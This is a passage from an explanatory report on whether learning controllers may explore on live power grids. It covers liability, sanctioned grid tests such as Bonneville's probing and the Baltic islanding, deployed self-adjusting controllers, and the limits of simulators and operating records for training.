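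Managers and engineers face a less consistent threat of penalties. Courts overturned the Chilean directors' fines, and the Florida settlement barred FERC and NERC from pursuing FPL's employees over the blackout. The possibility of an investigation may still make a manager cautious, particularly if most of the savings from a successful experiment would go to customers.

Taken together, these cases make liability a weaker reason against live exploration than the physical danger.

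### Operator and software vendor

A grid operator would probably buy a learning controller from a software company or develop one with its help. Regulators would still be likely to pursue the operator first, because reliability standards place duties on the organisations that own and run the grid. In Florida, the reliability coordinator, FRCC, had contracted its real-time work to FPL but still agreed to its own penalty of $350,000, according to Balch's *FERC Approves Stipulation and Consent Agreement with FRCC* (2010). An operator that handed decisions to a vendor's software would probably remain accountable for them in the same way.

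The operator could then try to recover its losses from the vendor, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at roughly the fees paid. If the fees were €2 million and a blackout cost €1.6 billion, the vendor would cover about 0.1% of the damage. Such caps often don't apply to gross negligence, so the two companies might argue over whether the vendor was reckless to supply a controller that explored at random, or the operator was reckless to switch that feature on.

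Customers might also sue the vendor, which a utility's tariff may not protect. In New York they would face the problem Strauss had, because they have no contract with the vendor. In the European Union, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable, without proof of negligence, for injuries and damage to private property caused by a defective product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. The directive does not cover lost sales or damage to property used only for business, which would make up much of the cost of a blackout.

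Blame for a failure may be hard to assign. Suppose the vendor supplies the learning algorithm and a shield, and the operator supplies grid data with one wrong relay setting, like the one E.ON Netz's dispatchers relied on in 2006. After six months of learning on the operator's grid, the controller takes a random action that the shield allows, and a line trips. The vendor can blame the data, and the operator can blame the shield for leaving no margin for bad data. Neither wrote the policy that brought the grid to that state, because the controller learned it.

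Courts have not settled how to divide responsibility in such a case, or whether the operator would lose its protection under the tariff if the vendor was reckless. The operator and vendor can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance who sets the exploration rate, who approves each new version of the policy and who must switch the controller off. That agreement would not bind a regulator or the customers who lost power.

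## The live tests and self-adjusting controls that grids do allow

System operators deliberately disturb working grids, despite the rules and the risk of liability. Some grids also have controllers that continually adjust themselves using live measurements. These are the hardest cases for the claim that live exploration is ruled out, because both involve acting on a grid while it serves customers, then using its response.

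### Test signals on the western grid

Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, has disturbed the western North American grid every year since 1999 to learn how well it damps slow swings between distant generators, like those in the 1996 blackout. Ordinary measurements give only a rough estimate of this damping, because the swings are usually faint, and random changes in demand obscure them.

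The tests use two pieces of equipment. One is the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line from Oregon to southern California whose flow can change very quickly. Staff vary the flow by up to 20 MW in a known pattern and look for the same pattern in measurements elsewhere. Twenty megawatts is about 0.02% of average demand on the western grid, and the test roughly doubles the random fluctuation that is always present. The other is the Chief Joseph brake, a resistor in Washington State. According to NASPI (2008), a North American group that works on synchronized grid measurements, the brake draws 1,400 MW for half a second. That is as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, but only about as much energy as an American home uses in a week.

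Bonneville Power Administration's *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) scheduled tests for 3 June and 9 September, each with a spare date a week later. Staff could start only if:

- the grid was within its operating limits and showed no unusual oscillations
- damping of the relevant north–south swing was above 9%, or above 5% if the link between British Columbia and Alberta was out of service
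- the intertie was carrying more than 1,000 MW
- two named transformers and a voltage-control device were in service.

Staff start with a small test to check the equipment, raising the flow by 20 MW for ten seconds and then lowering it by 20 MW for another ten. Next they send a 100-second test pattern and a few cycles of slow waves at four frequencies. They run the pattern for 20 minutes only after these tests, and switch in the brake once at the end. The sequence takes about an hour and a half.

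The test director must suspend the test if observers or system operators see a reason to stop. The listed reasons include an emergency anywhere on the western grid, a frequency below 59.90 hertz and a peak in the operators' workload. Probing ends immediately if any disturbance occurs. The plan has signature lines for four managers, and the agency notifies the reliability coordinator the day before the test.

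Such tests are also rare. WECC (2013), the reliability organisation for the western grid, counted 26 in 2012 and a total of 30 in 2009 and 2011, or about 19 a year over those three years. At one step per test, the 20,000 steps that agents in RL2Grid take before they begin to learn would take about a thousand years.

Engineers have also tested a new controller on the intertie. It damps swings by adjusting the line's flow, much as Ernst and colleagues' on-line agent did with a simulated line in 2004. Pierre, Elliott and colleagues, from Sandia National Laboratories and Montana Tech, first ran simulations to look for unsafe behaviour. Then, on the real grid, they tried several gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to a swing, and compared how the grid responded to the brake with the controller on and off.

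This comes close to live exploration, since the engineers tried settings to learn from the results. But they tried only a few gains and, unlike Ernst and colleagues' agent, had calculated the response to expect at each one.

### Lower voltage on alternate days

Distribution companies run another kind of trial to find out how much energy a lower voltage saves. Some appliances, such as older lamps, draw less power when the voltage falls, but others, such as heaters with thermostats, run for longer to compensate. The saving therefore depends on what appliances the feeder's customers own, which the company usually doesn't know.

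In a typical trial, the company lowers a feeder's voltage by a few percent one day, restores it the next, and alternates this way for weeks or months. Comparing neighbouring days removes much of the effect of weather and season. Engineers report the result as the percentage of energy saved for each 1% cut in voltage, and values between 0.5 and 1 are common. If the value is 0.7, a 3% cut saves 2.1%. If daily consumption still varies by 5% after correcting for weather, the company needs about 45 days at each voltage before that saving is twice its standard error.

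These trials are the clearest counterexample to a blanket ban on exploration. To learn how much a voltage setting helps, the company tries it on a feeder that is serving customers. A learning controller, rather than an engineer, could choose each day's voltage. It could even choose at random, which would make the comparison fairer if demand followed a regular pattern from day to day. Customers would face no more risk than in an ordinary trial, because the controller could choose only between two settings that the company already knows keep everyone's voltage within the legal range.

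### Three countries on their own

The Baltic test of February 2025 was far larger. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had run their grids as part of the Russian-controlled system and were about to join continental Europe's. At 09:09 on 8 February, they disconnected from Russia and Belarus and ran on their own for almost 29 hours. According to *Estonian, Latvian, and Lithuanian Power Systems Disconnected from Russian IPS/UPS System*, a statement by the Latvian operator AST, the three countries had to control their frequency without outside help during the test. They joined the continental grid at 14:05 the next day.

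The separation carried a real risk. Kutjuns's slides on the project, *Baltic Power Systems Synchronisation with Continental Europe* (2025), list total demand at the moment of separation as 3,285 MW and the energy stored in rotating machines as 30,742 megawatt-seconds. With so little stored energy, the sudden loss of a 400 MW power plant would have made the frequency initially fall by about 0.3 hertz per second. At noon on the first day, a public log showed a frequency deviation of 0.4 hertz, according to Switchgear Magazine's *Estonian, Latvian, and Lithuanian Power Systems Successfully Synchronised With Continental Europe*. The continental grid normally stays within 0.05 hertz of its target frequency.

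But the operators had prepared for years. Studies begun with the Polish operator in 2009 had worked out how much stored energy and frequency control the three countries would need. By the day of the test, six of nine planned synchronous condensers were in service. These are large spinning machines that generate no power but slow changes in frequency, and if all six were running, they supplied more than a third of the stored energy. European Interest's *The Baltic electricity system is ready to disconnect from the Russian grid* reports that a group of continental operators approved the test programme beforehand. An agreement on urgent synchronisation, in place since 2022, suggests that the Baltic operators could have asked to connect to Poland early if the test had gone badly.

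The frequency tests did not affect customers, and voltages on the 330-kilovolt grid changed as planned, according to a note from the Council of the European Union (2025). The continental operators still treated the connection as a trial. They monitored it for more than nine months before confirming that the three countries met the requirements for a permanent link, according to Lithuania's Ministry of Energy (2025).

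The Baltic test shows that operators will put a whole region at some risk to answer a question they cannot fully answer in a simulator. But it gives little support to trial and error, because the operators ran it once, after about 15 years of study, to confirm a prediction.

### A controller that adjusts itself

Some controllers change their own settings every minute, without an engineer planning each change. *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization* (Ortmann, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) describes one that went live in December 2022 on a distribution grid supplying 100,000 people in northern Switzerland. It adjusts 16 solar inverters at one site, which together can supply or absorb up to 480 kilovars of reactive power. The grid's owner pays a penalty or earns a small reward depending on how much reactive power flows through its substation,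 so the controller is designed to keep that flow in the profitable range without breaking voltage limits.

The method, *online feedback optimization*, turns a standard optimization procedure into a controller. In its simplest form, each new setting is

q(k+1) = q(k) − α · ∇f(q(k))

where q(k) is the reactive power at step k, f is the cost, ∇f is the slope of the cost and α sets the size of the step. The controller moves a little in the direction that should reduce the cost, measures the grid, and repeats. The Swiss version also checks each step against the inverters' capacity and the voltage limits.

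To keep the voltage within its limits, the controller needs only the *sensitivity*, which is how much the voltage changes when reactive power changes slightly. It does not need a full model of the grid. Ortmann and colleagues calculated the sensitivity once from a model and left it fixed. *Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids* (Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2019) compared the method with conventional optimization in an earlier experiment on a laboratory grid. Conventional optimization needed an accurate grid model and measurements of every load to regulate the voltage properly, while the feedback controller stayed within the limits without either.

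An error in the sensitivity does limited harm. Suppose the controller calculates that a step will lower the voltage by 2 volts, but the voltage falls by 3. The step was still in the right direction, and the controller corrects for the error in size by calculating its next step from the newly measured voltage. A random action may be wrong in both direction and size.

If the sensitivity had the wrong sign, each correction would make the problem worse. That is unlikely on a feeder, where absorbing more reactive power lowers the voltage. The sign is less certain for switching operations in a meshed transmission grid, as the coupling at Landesbergen in 2006 showed.

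The Swiss controller also doesn't learn the way a reinforcement-learning agent does. Its settings change, but its policy stays the same, so engineers can study the policy before they install it. If measurements stop arriving for five minutes, the controller signals the inverters to stop exchanging reactive power. If the inverters lose contact with the controller, they stop the exchange on their own.

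Live operation still revealed problems that the engineers had not planned for. At low output, the inverters sometimes supplied reactive power when the controller had commanded them to absorb it, because older standards did not require them to follow such commands below 5% of their rating. New settings also took about four minutes to take effect. A voltage violation could therefore last that long, while the relevant German standard allows one minute. No violations occurred on this grid in the first months, so the deployment did not test how well the controller handles them.

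### When the controller learns the sensitivity

Feedback optimization can move closer to exploration if the controller estimates the sensitivity from live data. Dong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Successive Linearization for Optimal Voltage Control*, tested such a method in simulation. It looks at recent changes in reactive power Δu and the voltage changes Δy that followed, and finds the sensitivity matrix S that fits them best:

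minimize Σ ω^(k−l) · ‖Δy_l − S · Δu_l‖²

Here k is the present step, l runs over recent steps, and ω is a number below 1 that gives older data less weight. The controller then picks the best new setting according to this estimate, but may move no further than a set distance r from the present one, because the estimate is reliable only near settings the controller has recently used.

The fit needs enough variety in the data. If two inverters have always changed together, the fit cannot separate their effects. With 16 independently controlled inverters, the record must contain at least 16 sufficiently different changes. Engineers could hold the grid at one operating point and nudge each inverter, but this takes time, so Dong and colleagues instead use the changes that the controller already makes as it improves the voltage.

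A controller of this kind explores a little, since it uses its own actions to find out how the grid responds. This exploration is safe because voltage responds smoothly to reactive power, so small steps have small effects. The proof also assumes that the grid is not close to voltage collapse and that other demand and generation stay fixed while the controller converges. A real feeder would meet the second assumption only approximately.

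### What the Jiangsu prototype did

The best-known learned controller in a control room is in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. Diao, Shi and colleagues installed a prototype there in November 2019, as they report in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020). The prototype exchanged data with the control centre's software every five minutes and chose voltage settings for 12 generators at five power plants around the city of Zhangjiagang. The paper also describes "periodic online training", which sounds like live exploration.

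The agent trained on the power-flow program that system operators use to calculate voltages and line flows. Every five minutes, the control centre supplied a snapshot of the real grid. The agent tried actions, including random ones at the start, only on a simulated copy, and the program calculated the results. "Online" meant that fresh snapshots kept arriving and that the team updated the agent twice a week.

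The team collected 7,249 snapshots in about six weeks. The agent found valid settings for all but about 43 of them (99.41%) and reduced calculated transmission losses by 3.6% on average. In 1,019 snapshots the voltage was outside its limits, and the agent fully corrected all but five. But it struggled with the first 150 snapshots, equivalent to twelve and a half hours of grid time. The settings were not sent to real power plants, where the agent would have been learning on a city's power supply.

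It is less clear whether the plants ever received the trained agent's settings. Diao and colleagues never say that anyone applied them. They call their results numerical simulations, and they say a separate pilot "in a closed-loop form", which would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone, was still under way. *Grid Mind*, Duan's project page, describes the wider system as support for grid operators. The prototype most likely advised the operators or ran alongside them, close to what engineers call shadow mode. No results from the closed-loop pilot seem to have appeared.

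Di Shi, one of the prototype's developers, was still cautious four years later. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), written with staff of ISO New England, the system operator for six US states, Shi, Zhang and colleagues call practical deployment "nascent". They tested agents on ISO New England's own grid model, not on the real grid, and the agents corrected every voltage violation after ten outages that were not in their training.

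### Cooling systems, coal plants and control rooms

Learned controllers have gone further in buildings than on power grids. Su and colleagues report that in Google's data centres, a controller from the AI company DeepMind reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effect of possible cooling settings and selects the one that should use least energy within safety limits. A local control system checks the choice before carrying it out. A similar controller cut cooling energy by about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two other commercial sites. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS cut annual electricity use by nearly 12% in pilots at small data centres.

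A cooling system tolerates mistakes well. Air and water take minutes to warm up, so the ordinary controls have time to step in.

DeepThermal, a system for coal-fired power plants in China, shows how a controller can be used on live equipment without exploring on it. Su and colleagues report that its developers trained it entirely on one to two years of operating records, with data from more than 800 sensors. It learned to set about 100 variables that control how the coal burns. The results were still uncertain when it chose a combination of settings that no operator had used, but the team faced that uncertainty after training, in a few supervised live experiments of 60 to 90 minutes. In those experiments, the controller raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52%, and four large plants have installed it.

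There is less public evidence from system operators. ERCOT says it uses machine learning for forecasts and recommendations. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) describes wider use in China. A platform launched in July 2026 handles forecasting, dispatch and trading for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydroelectric, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. The platform cut the time needed to forecast river flows and plan operations from one or two hours to about ten minutes. AI also schedules car charging and other flexible demand through *virtual power plants*, which coordinate many small devices. By June 2026, China's virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts, eight times as much as the 500,000 home inverters in the earlier example. None of the uses Xinhua describes involves a controller that learns by trying unknown actions on the grid.

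There seems to be no published field trial of a reinforcement-learning controller that learned by trial and error on a public feeder or a microgrid. Su and colleagues' list of real deployments includes none, and *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids*, a 2024 survey, describes deep reinforcement learning for distribution grids as "still far from practical deployment". A company may have run an unpublished trial, but if online learning on feeders were routine, these surveys would probably mention it.

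### What the permitted cases have in common

| Case | Size | What engineers knew beforehand | How it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on the western grid | 20 MW up or down | Response in earlier tests | Staff end the signal |
| Chief Joseph brake | 1,400 MW | Response in earlier tests | After half a second |
| Alternating voltage | A few percent | Voltage stays within the legal range | Staff restore the setting |
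| Baltic test | Three countries, 29 hours | Years of studies | Probably by connecting to Poland early |
| Swiss controller | 480 kilovars | Direction and rough size of each effect | Inverters stop exchanging reactive power |

In each case, engineers had good reason to expect the grid to stay within its limits. The disturbance had a known maximum size and could be stopped before serious harm spread. People supervised the planned tests and had approval for them. Engineers ran most tests to answer a specific question, such as how well the grid damps a swing, and ended them once they had the answer.

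The live test that began the 2008 blackout in Florida was also meant to answer a specific question, but that did not make it safe, because protection had been disabled and the system operator did not know.

Some permitted cases do not meet every condition. The Baltic test was not small, and its operators compensated with far more preparation. The Swiss controller is not used to answer a single question and runs day and night without a person approving each step, but it has a fixed policy and an automatic fallback. Prediction, a known maximum and a way to stop therefore seem essential. Supervision and approval help ensure that these three are in place.

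The main effect of asking a specific question is to limit the number of trials. Bonneville's engineers want to know only a few numbers about the grid, while a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn the best action for every situation it might meet, which may take 100,000 steps even on a small grid. Nobody could prepare each of those steps the way Bonneville prepares a brake test. The operator would have to approve the whole set of actions in advance, and could do so only if it could show that they were all safe.

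### Voltage settings within the legal band

A learning controller that selects a feeder's voltage once a day can meet all of these conditions. For example, engineers could choose five settings and use measurements at both ends of the feeder to confirm that each one keeps every customer within the legal range. The controller would then only have to learn which setting uses the least energy, and staff or an automatic rule could restore the normal setting within minutes.

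Faster control needs more checking. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* proposes a power-flow calculation before each action. If the calculation predicts a voltage outside the limits, a software module that imitates a human operator first tries switching a capacitor, then adjusts a battery's reactive power and finally its active power. The agent learns from the corrected actions. In simulation, this reduced the severity of violations. But the same simulator ran both the calculation and the test feeder, so a utility would also need a voltage margin to cover the errors in its model.

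### One battery on a feeder

Engineers can often check a single battery by looking only at its maximum charging and discharging power. The voltage at the battery changes by roughly R · P / V, where R is the resistance of the wires back to the transformer, P is the battery's power and V is the voltage. For a 50-kilowatt battery on a 400-volt feeder with a resistance of 0.1 ohms, the change is 12.5 volts between phases, or about 7 volts at a household socket.

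If sockets there range from 222 to 240 volts over the year without the battery, they will stay between about 215 and 247 volts whatever the battery does, which is within the European range of 207 to 253. If the wires and transformer can also carry the current, a controller could charge and discharge the battery at random without breaking a limit. It might waste energy, wear out the battery or leave it empty when its owner needs it, but most of that harm would affect the owner, who can agree to it.

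If a second, identical battery at the same point discharged at the same time, the voltage could reach 254 volts, just over the limit. Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, studied this problem in simulations of home batteries. Each battery has its own agent, trained only on data from its own smart meter, and several agents reacting in the same way can push the voltage outside its limits. They propose a coordination step that scales back the agents' actions. A company that allows one battery to explore therefore has to know about every other exploring battery on the feeder.

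### An islanded campus microgrid

A *microgrid* is a small local grid, for instance on a university campus, that can disconnect from the main grid and run by itself. While it is connected, the main grid covers any shortfall, so a controller can safely try different schedules for the microgrid's batteries and generators if the connection can carry the difference. Once the microgrid disconnects, a shortfall means someone loses power. For this reason, Pan and colleagues count unmet demand during outages as a hard violation in their simulated data-centre microgrid.

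Frequency also changes much faster on an island. If the running generators are rated at 5 MW and their rotation stores enough energy to supply that output for two seconds, a sudden shortfall of 200 kilowatts makes the frequency fall by half a hertz per second. A controller that varied the generators' output at random could black out the campus before anyone noticed.

However, a failure would affect only the campus. The university could warn everyone, move laboratories and medical equipment onto separate supplies, and run the trial during a holiday. It could also keep a diesel generator running under ordinary frequency control and let the learning controller make only slower decisions, such as when to charge a battery. A planned trial with these precautions could be acceptable, but not during a real outage, because the campus could not fall back on the main grid and people would depend on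 the little power they had.

### What remains ruled out

Live exploration is ruled out when nobody has shown in advance that the available actions keep the grid within its limits, or when the effects could spread faster than anyone could stop them. This rules out almost all switching on a transmission grid by an agent that chooses its own experiments. It also rules out learning to control frequency on an island grid and trying a new policy on a large fleet of devices at once.

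A controller that looks for the cheapest of several settings already known to be safe could work on a feeder today, and perhaps on a transmission grid among layouts that a contingency analysis has cleared. But trying safe settings cannot teach it how to rescue a grid that is already close to its limits, and no operator would let it practise on one. The TenneT study suggests that learned switching could be most useful on such a grid, so a controller would have to gain that experience elsewhere.

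## Where training data can come from instead

A controller that is not allowed to practise on a stressed grid can still learn from simulators, operating records, laboratory rigs and measurements from live tests. Exploration is useful because it reveals the effects of untried actions, so the main test of a substitute is how well it predicts those effects.

### What simulators include and omit

A simulator gives an answer for any action, including one that would black out the real grid. Whether the answer is right depends on the equations inside it. Engineers usually describe a grid with two sets:

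dx/dt = f(x, y, u)

0 = g(x, y, u)

Here x stands for quantities that take time to change, such as generator speeds, y for voltages and currents that adjust almost at once, and u for the controller's settings. A *steady-state* model, also called a power-flow model, solves only for a balance in which dx/dt is zero. A *dynamic* model computes how x changes in the seconds after a disturbance. Some dynamic models represent only the size and timing of the alternating-current wave. *Electromagnetic transient* (EMT) models compute the wave itself, and engineers often need them to reproduce the fast electronics in solar, wind and battery plants.

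| Model | Typical time step | Steps for five minutes of grid time | Failures it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state | 5 minutes | 1 | Overloads, voltages outside limits, lack of N-1 margin |
| Dynamic | 1/240 of a second | 72,000 | Growing oscillations, generators falling out of step, frequency collapse |
| EMT | 50 millionths of a second | 6 million | Clashes between inverter controls, trips by their internal protection |

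Grid2Op and the benchmarks built on it are steady-state simulators. With correct data, the dispatchers at Landesbergen in 2006 could have used such a model to see that coupling the busbars would raise the current. It would have been less useful for predicting what happened next. In RL2Grid, according to Marchesini and colleagues, an overloaded line stays in service for two steps, or ten minutes, before the simulator disconnects it, whereas the relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line after two seconds.

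A steady-state model also cannot show whether the grid ever reaches the new balance. A learner trained only on steady states would not learn to avoid opening the one line between Oregon and California whose loss makes oscillations grow, if the resulting flows and voltages looked acceptable.

Researchers accept this gap largely because dynamic simulation takes so much computation. A training run of 100,000 five-minute decisions would need 7.2 billion dynamic steps. Simulating only the ten seconds after each action would reduce that to 240 million, but would miss slower problems such as a gradual voltage decline.

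A neural network can imitate a slow simulator and run much faster. Alsheikhi, Farhadi and Zamanifar (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems*, report that using a network trained with the physical equations built in cut controller training time by about half. They warn that networks trained only on data do badly in situations the data hardly cover. Even a perfect imitation would omit whatever the original simulator omits.

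### The coverage gap in operating records

Operating records come from the real grid, so they reflect all of its physics, including the parts no modeller thought of. But they show results only for actions that operators took. Marchesini and colleagues note that operators choose layouts by hand, based on what they have done before, and prefer to keep the starting layout when the grid is healthy. Some important tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021, *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*).

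Suppose a utility has ten years of five-minute records, about 1.05 million in all, and a certain line was above 95% of its rating in 0.1% of them. That leaves 1,050 records of the situation the controller is supposed to handle, and if each episode of heavy loading lasted two hours, they come from only about 44 episodes. If operators chose one of five familiar actions in 99% of these records, they chose something else in only about ten. If the controller has 50 possible actions, as on the easiest level of RL2Grid, at least 35 of them never appear in these records. If the grid collapses once in 25 years on average, there is a two-in-three chance that the full ten years of records contain no collapse.

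More data of the same kind would help little. To estimate how a new policy would have performed, analysts can weight each recorded result by

π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

where π is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and μ is the probability that the operators took it. If the operators took an action once in 1,000 such situations and the new policy always takes it, one record has to stand for 1,000 decisions. If they never took it, μ is zero and the records offer no estimate.

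Records can also mislead about familiar actions, because operators often act on information that nobody logs. If they open a line only after a study shows that doing so is safe, opening it will look safe in general from the records.

Some failures have no precedent in the records. The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout of April 2025 called it the first of its kind because overvoltage caused it, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). A controller trained only on records of earlier European blackouts could not have learned from them how to prevent one like it.

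Records are much more useful as realistic starting points for simulated trials, as in the Jiangsu prototype. Learning directly from records can also work where people have already varied the settings widely, as operators of coal-fired boilers had before DeepThermal was trained.

### Real equipment on a simulated grid

*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing replaces part of the simulation with a real device, such as an inverter. A computer calculates the voltage at the inverter's terminals, and an amplifier applies it. Sensors measure the resulting current, and the computer uses it to calculate the next voltage, thousands of times a second. Engineers can black out the simulated grid as often as they like and see how the inverter reacts, including any behaviour missing from the manufacturer's model.

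A learning controller can explore freely on such a rig, but the rig has to run in real time, so 100,000 five-minute decisions would take as long as on a working grid. The rig is far more practical for short emergencies, since 20,000 ten-second trials would take just over two days. Its main weakness is that everything outside the device is still a model. A rig with one inverter can show how that inverter responds to a fault, but not how 200 solar plants with different settings would affect one another.

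Measurements on the grid can correct some of the model's remaining errors. If a model predicts 12% damping and Bonneville's annual test measures 9%, engineers know something in the model is wrong. Once they fix it, a controller can explore in the corrected model without acting on the grid. But small tests on a healthy grid mainly show how it responds to small disturbances, so engineers must still rely on the model's equations to predict what happens when lines trip and voltages fall.

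### August 1996

Models can be least accurate in the situations where a controller most needs them. The standard example is the outage of 10 August 1996, which cut off 7.49 million customers in western North America. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) ran the recorded sequence of events through the regional utilities' planning model and compared the result with what had happened.

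Five minutes after the first line sagged and tripped, 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to disconnect one after another because their protection malfunctioned. The disconnections started the power swings, which grew until the lines between Oregon and California tripped and the grid broke into four islands.

In the standard model, the swings died out. Voltages did not decline, and the frequency dip after the McNary generators tripped was only 60% as deep as the real one. A controller trained on this model would have learned that the grid could ride through these events without help.

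Kosterev and colleagues had to make five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

- They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current line to California with a detailed one. As the voltage fell, the real line's controls had stopped holding its power steady, and the line had joined in the swings.
- They added the automatic system that raises output after a loss of generation. It had drawn most of the extra power from plants in the upper Columbia area, which put more load on transmission lines that were already stressed.
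- They removed the speed governors of large steam turbines, because many such plants take minutes to raise their output.
- They added the slower voltage controls at hydroelectric plants on the lower Columbia.
- They modelled part of the demand as electric motors, since air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running that Saturday.

The corrected model reproduced the growing swings closely.

| Stage | Recorded | Corrected simulation |
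|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 Hz, damping 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After automatic controls raised generation | 0.242 Hz, damping −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, damping −2.62% |
| Just before the grid broke up | 0.217 Hz, damping −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, damping −6.35% |

This match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, because the engineers already knew how the grid had behaved. After the first four changes, the simulation still showed too much damping, so they included more motors in the model of demand to bring the simulation closer to the recordings. More motors were plausible on a hot day, but a different mix of corrections might have fitted the recordings about as well and predicted a different response to the next disturbance.

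The outage led to much more testing of models. In 1997, the western reliability council began a major effort to improve them, including compulsory tests of generating units, according to EPRI's *Power Plant Modeling and Parameter Derivation for Power System Studies* (2007). *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) describes how power plants had to update their tests every five years and how the results were used directly to check the regional model.

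### Inverters that do not match their models

The same problem has returned with inverters at solar, wind and battery plants. Software largely determines how an inverter reacts to a fault. Texas RE's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* explains that a setting can make an inverter disconnect even when its hardware is under no strain.

NERC examined ten disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC's own studies could not reproduce them even afterwards (*Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, 2025).

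To find out why, NERC asked plant owners for the settings installed in the field and compared them with several versions of the models for 150 plants. The voltage at which an inverter switches to its special mode for riding through a fault matched the model of the whole interconnected grid in only 27% of cases. The setting that determines how strongly a plant cuts its output when the frequency is too high matched in 30%. The models were more reliable on the simpler question of whether a plant responded to frequency at all, which matched in 87% of cases.

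The owners' model files agreed much better with the model data they had reported separately than with the field settings. For the fault-mode voltage, the files matched the reported data in 93% of cases but the field settings in only 38%. Two simulators built from the same files could therefore agree almost perfectly and both be wrong about the plant.

These percentages include mismatches regardless of size, and some would make little difference to a simulation. Some of the field settings may also be wrong, because many owners had trouble finding them and relied on manufacturers or consultants. A modeller would have to get the settings from the same owners, so a simulation could contain the same errors.

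There is some evidence of improvement in Texas, where no event of this kind reached 500 MW in 2025, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026). But the causes included failed backup power supplies, vibration sensors and faulty frequency measurements, which a typical grid model would not contain. MRO's *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* raises the same concern about data centres, which can also disconnect suddenly during a disturbance.

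### Training on a wrong model in the New England study

An inaccurate model can still produce a good controller. In a study with ISO New England, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained agents on faulty grid models and tested them on accurate ones. The agents adjusted generators to bring voltages back to between 95% and 105% of nominal. The faulty models had errors in line *impedance*, which determines how current divides between lines and how much voltage drops along them. The team compared four training models: an exact one, two with an error on a single line (8% in one, 20% in the other), and one with random errors of up to 20% in either direction on every line.

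Each test used 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes. On a 200-bus grid, agents trained on the faulty models still performed almost as well as possible and usually corrected the voltage with one action. The errors had a larger effect on power losses. This is good evidence that a controller trained on an imperfect simulator need not fail on the real grid.

A simple example shows why the agents coped. Suppose a bus is at 94% of nominal voltage, and the agent takes an action that, based on the agent's training, should raise it by 2 points, to 96%. If the true effect is 20% smaller, the bus reaches 95.6%, which is still within limits. The agent also receives the true voltage before its next action, so it can correct any remaining error.

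Leaving physics out of a model can do more damage. When the transformer near Granada tripped in April 2025, the transmission voltage was about 104.5% of nominal, within the range that Shi and colleagues count as normal. An agent trained on a model that left out both the relay's incorrect settings and the transformer's voltage ratio would have learned that this voltage was harmless. Changing the impedance of every line by 20% would not have corrected this, because the model had no relay that could trip the transformer.

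The test of faulty models also used only two benchmark grids, with 14 and 200 buses. The study used ISO New England's own model separately, to test whether agents could handle line outages. A steady-state program calculated the results in both training and testing, so no agent could have failed by causing an oscillation or triggering an inverter's protection. The study shows that voltage controllers can tolerate moderate errors in known quantities. It does not test what happens when the simulator lacks something important, as the western model did in 1996.

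### Varying the model, correcting it and adding events

One remedy is to train the agent on many versions of the model. At the start of each episode, the program draws line impedances, generator responses and other uncertain values from plausible ranges. The agent has to find a policy that works well across these versions instead of exploiting the quirks of one. This guards only against errors in the values that the designers thought to vary. Varying every number in the 1996 model, for example, would not have added the automatic generation control it lacked.

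Random variation can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a collapse occurs only when five values are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If the program draws them independently, that happens in one episode out of 100,000. Designers can search for the worst combinations, but a controller trained against all of them may become too cautious to be useful.

Recalibration uses measurements to narrow the range. Allen and Kosterev (2013), in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers pick a recorded disturbance, reconstruct the grid's state just before it, run the disturbance through the dynamic model and compare the two responses. They can then look for the parameters θ that minimize

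Σ (measured(t) − simulated(t; θ))²

where the sum runs over the moments t of the recording. The fit corrects only what the disturbance affected. A small frequency dip reveals nothing about protection that acts only in a large one. Different errors can also look alike. If too few motors or too strong a generator control would each explain the same excess damping, one recording cannot settle which to fix.

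A calibrated model also goes out of date. Allen and Kosterev warn that models drift from the real grid as equipment and demand change, and that errors too small to matter individually add up. In February 2026, FERC approved new standards on sharing data and validating models, according to Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026). One requires planners to compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Approves Solar-Wind Modeling Rules to Prevent Blackouts*. An inverter's behaviour can change much faster than that, for example if a software update resets a plant's controls to factory values, which NERC asked owners to prevent in a 2025 alert.

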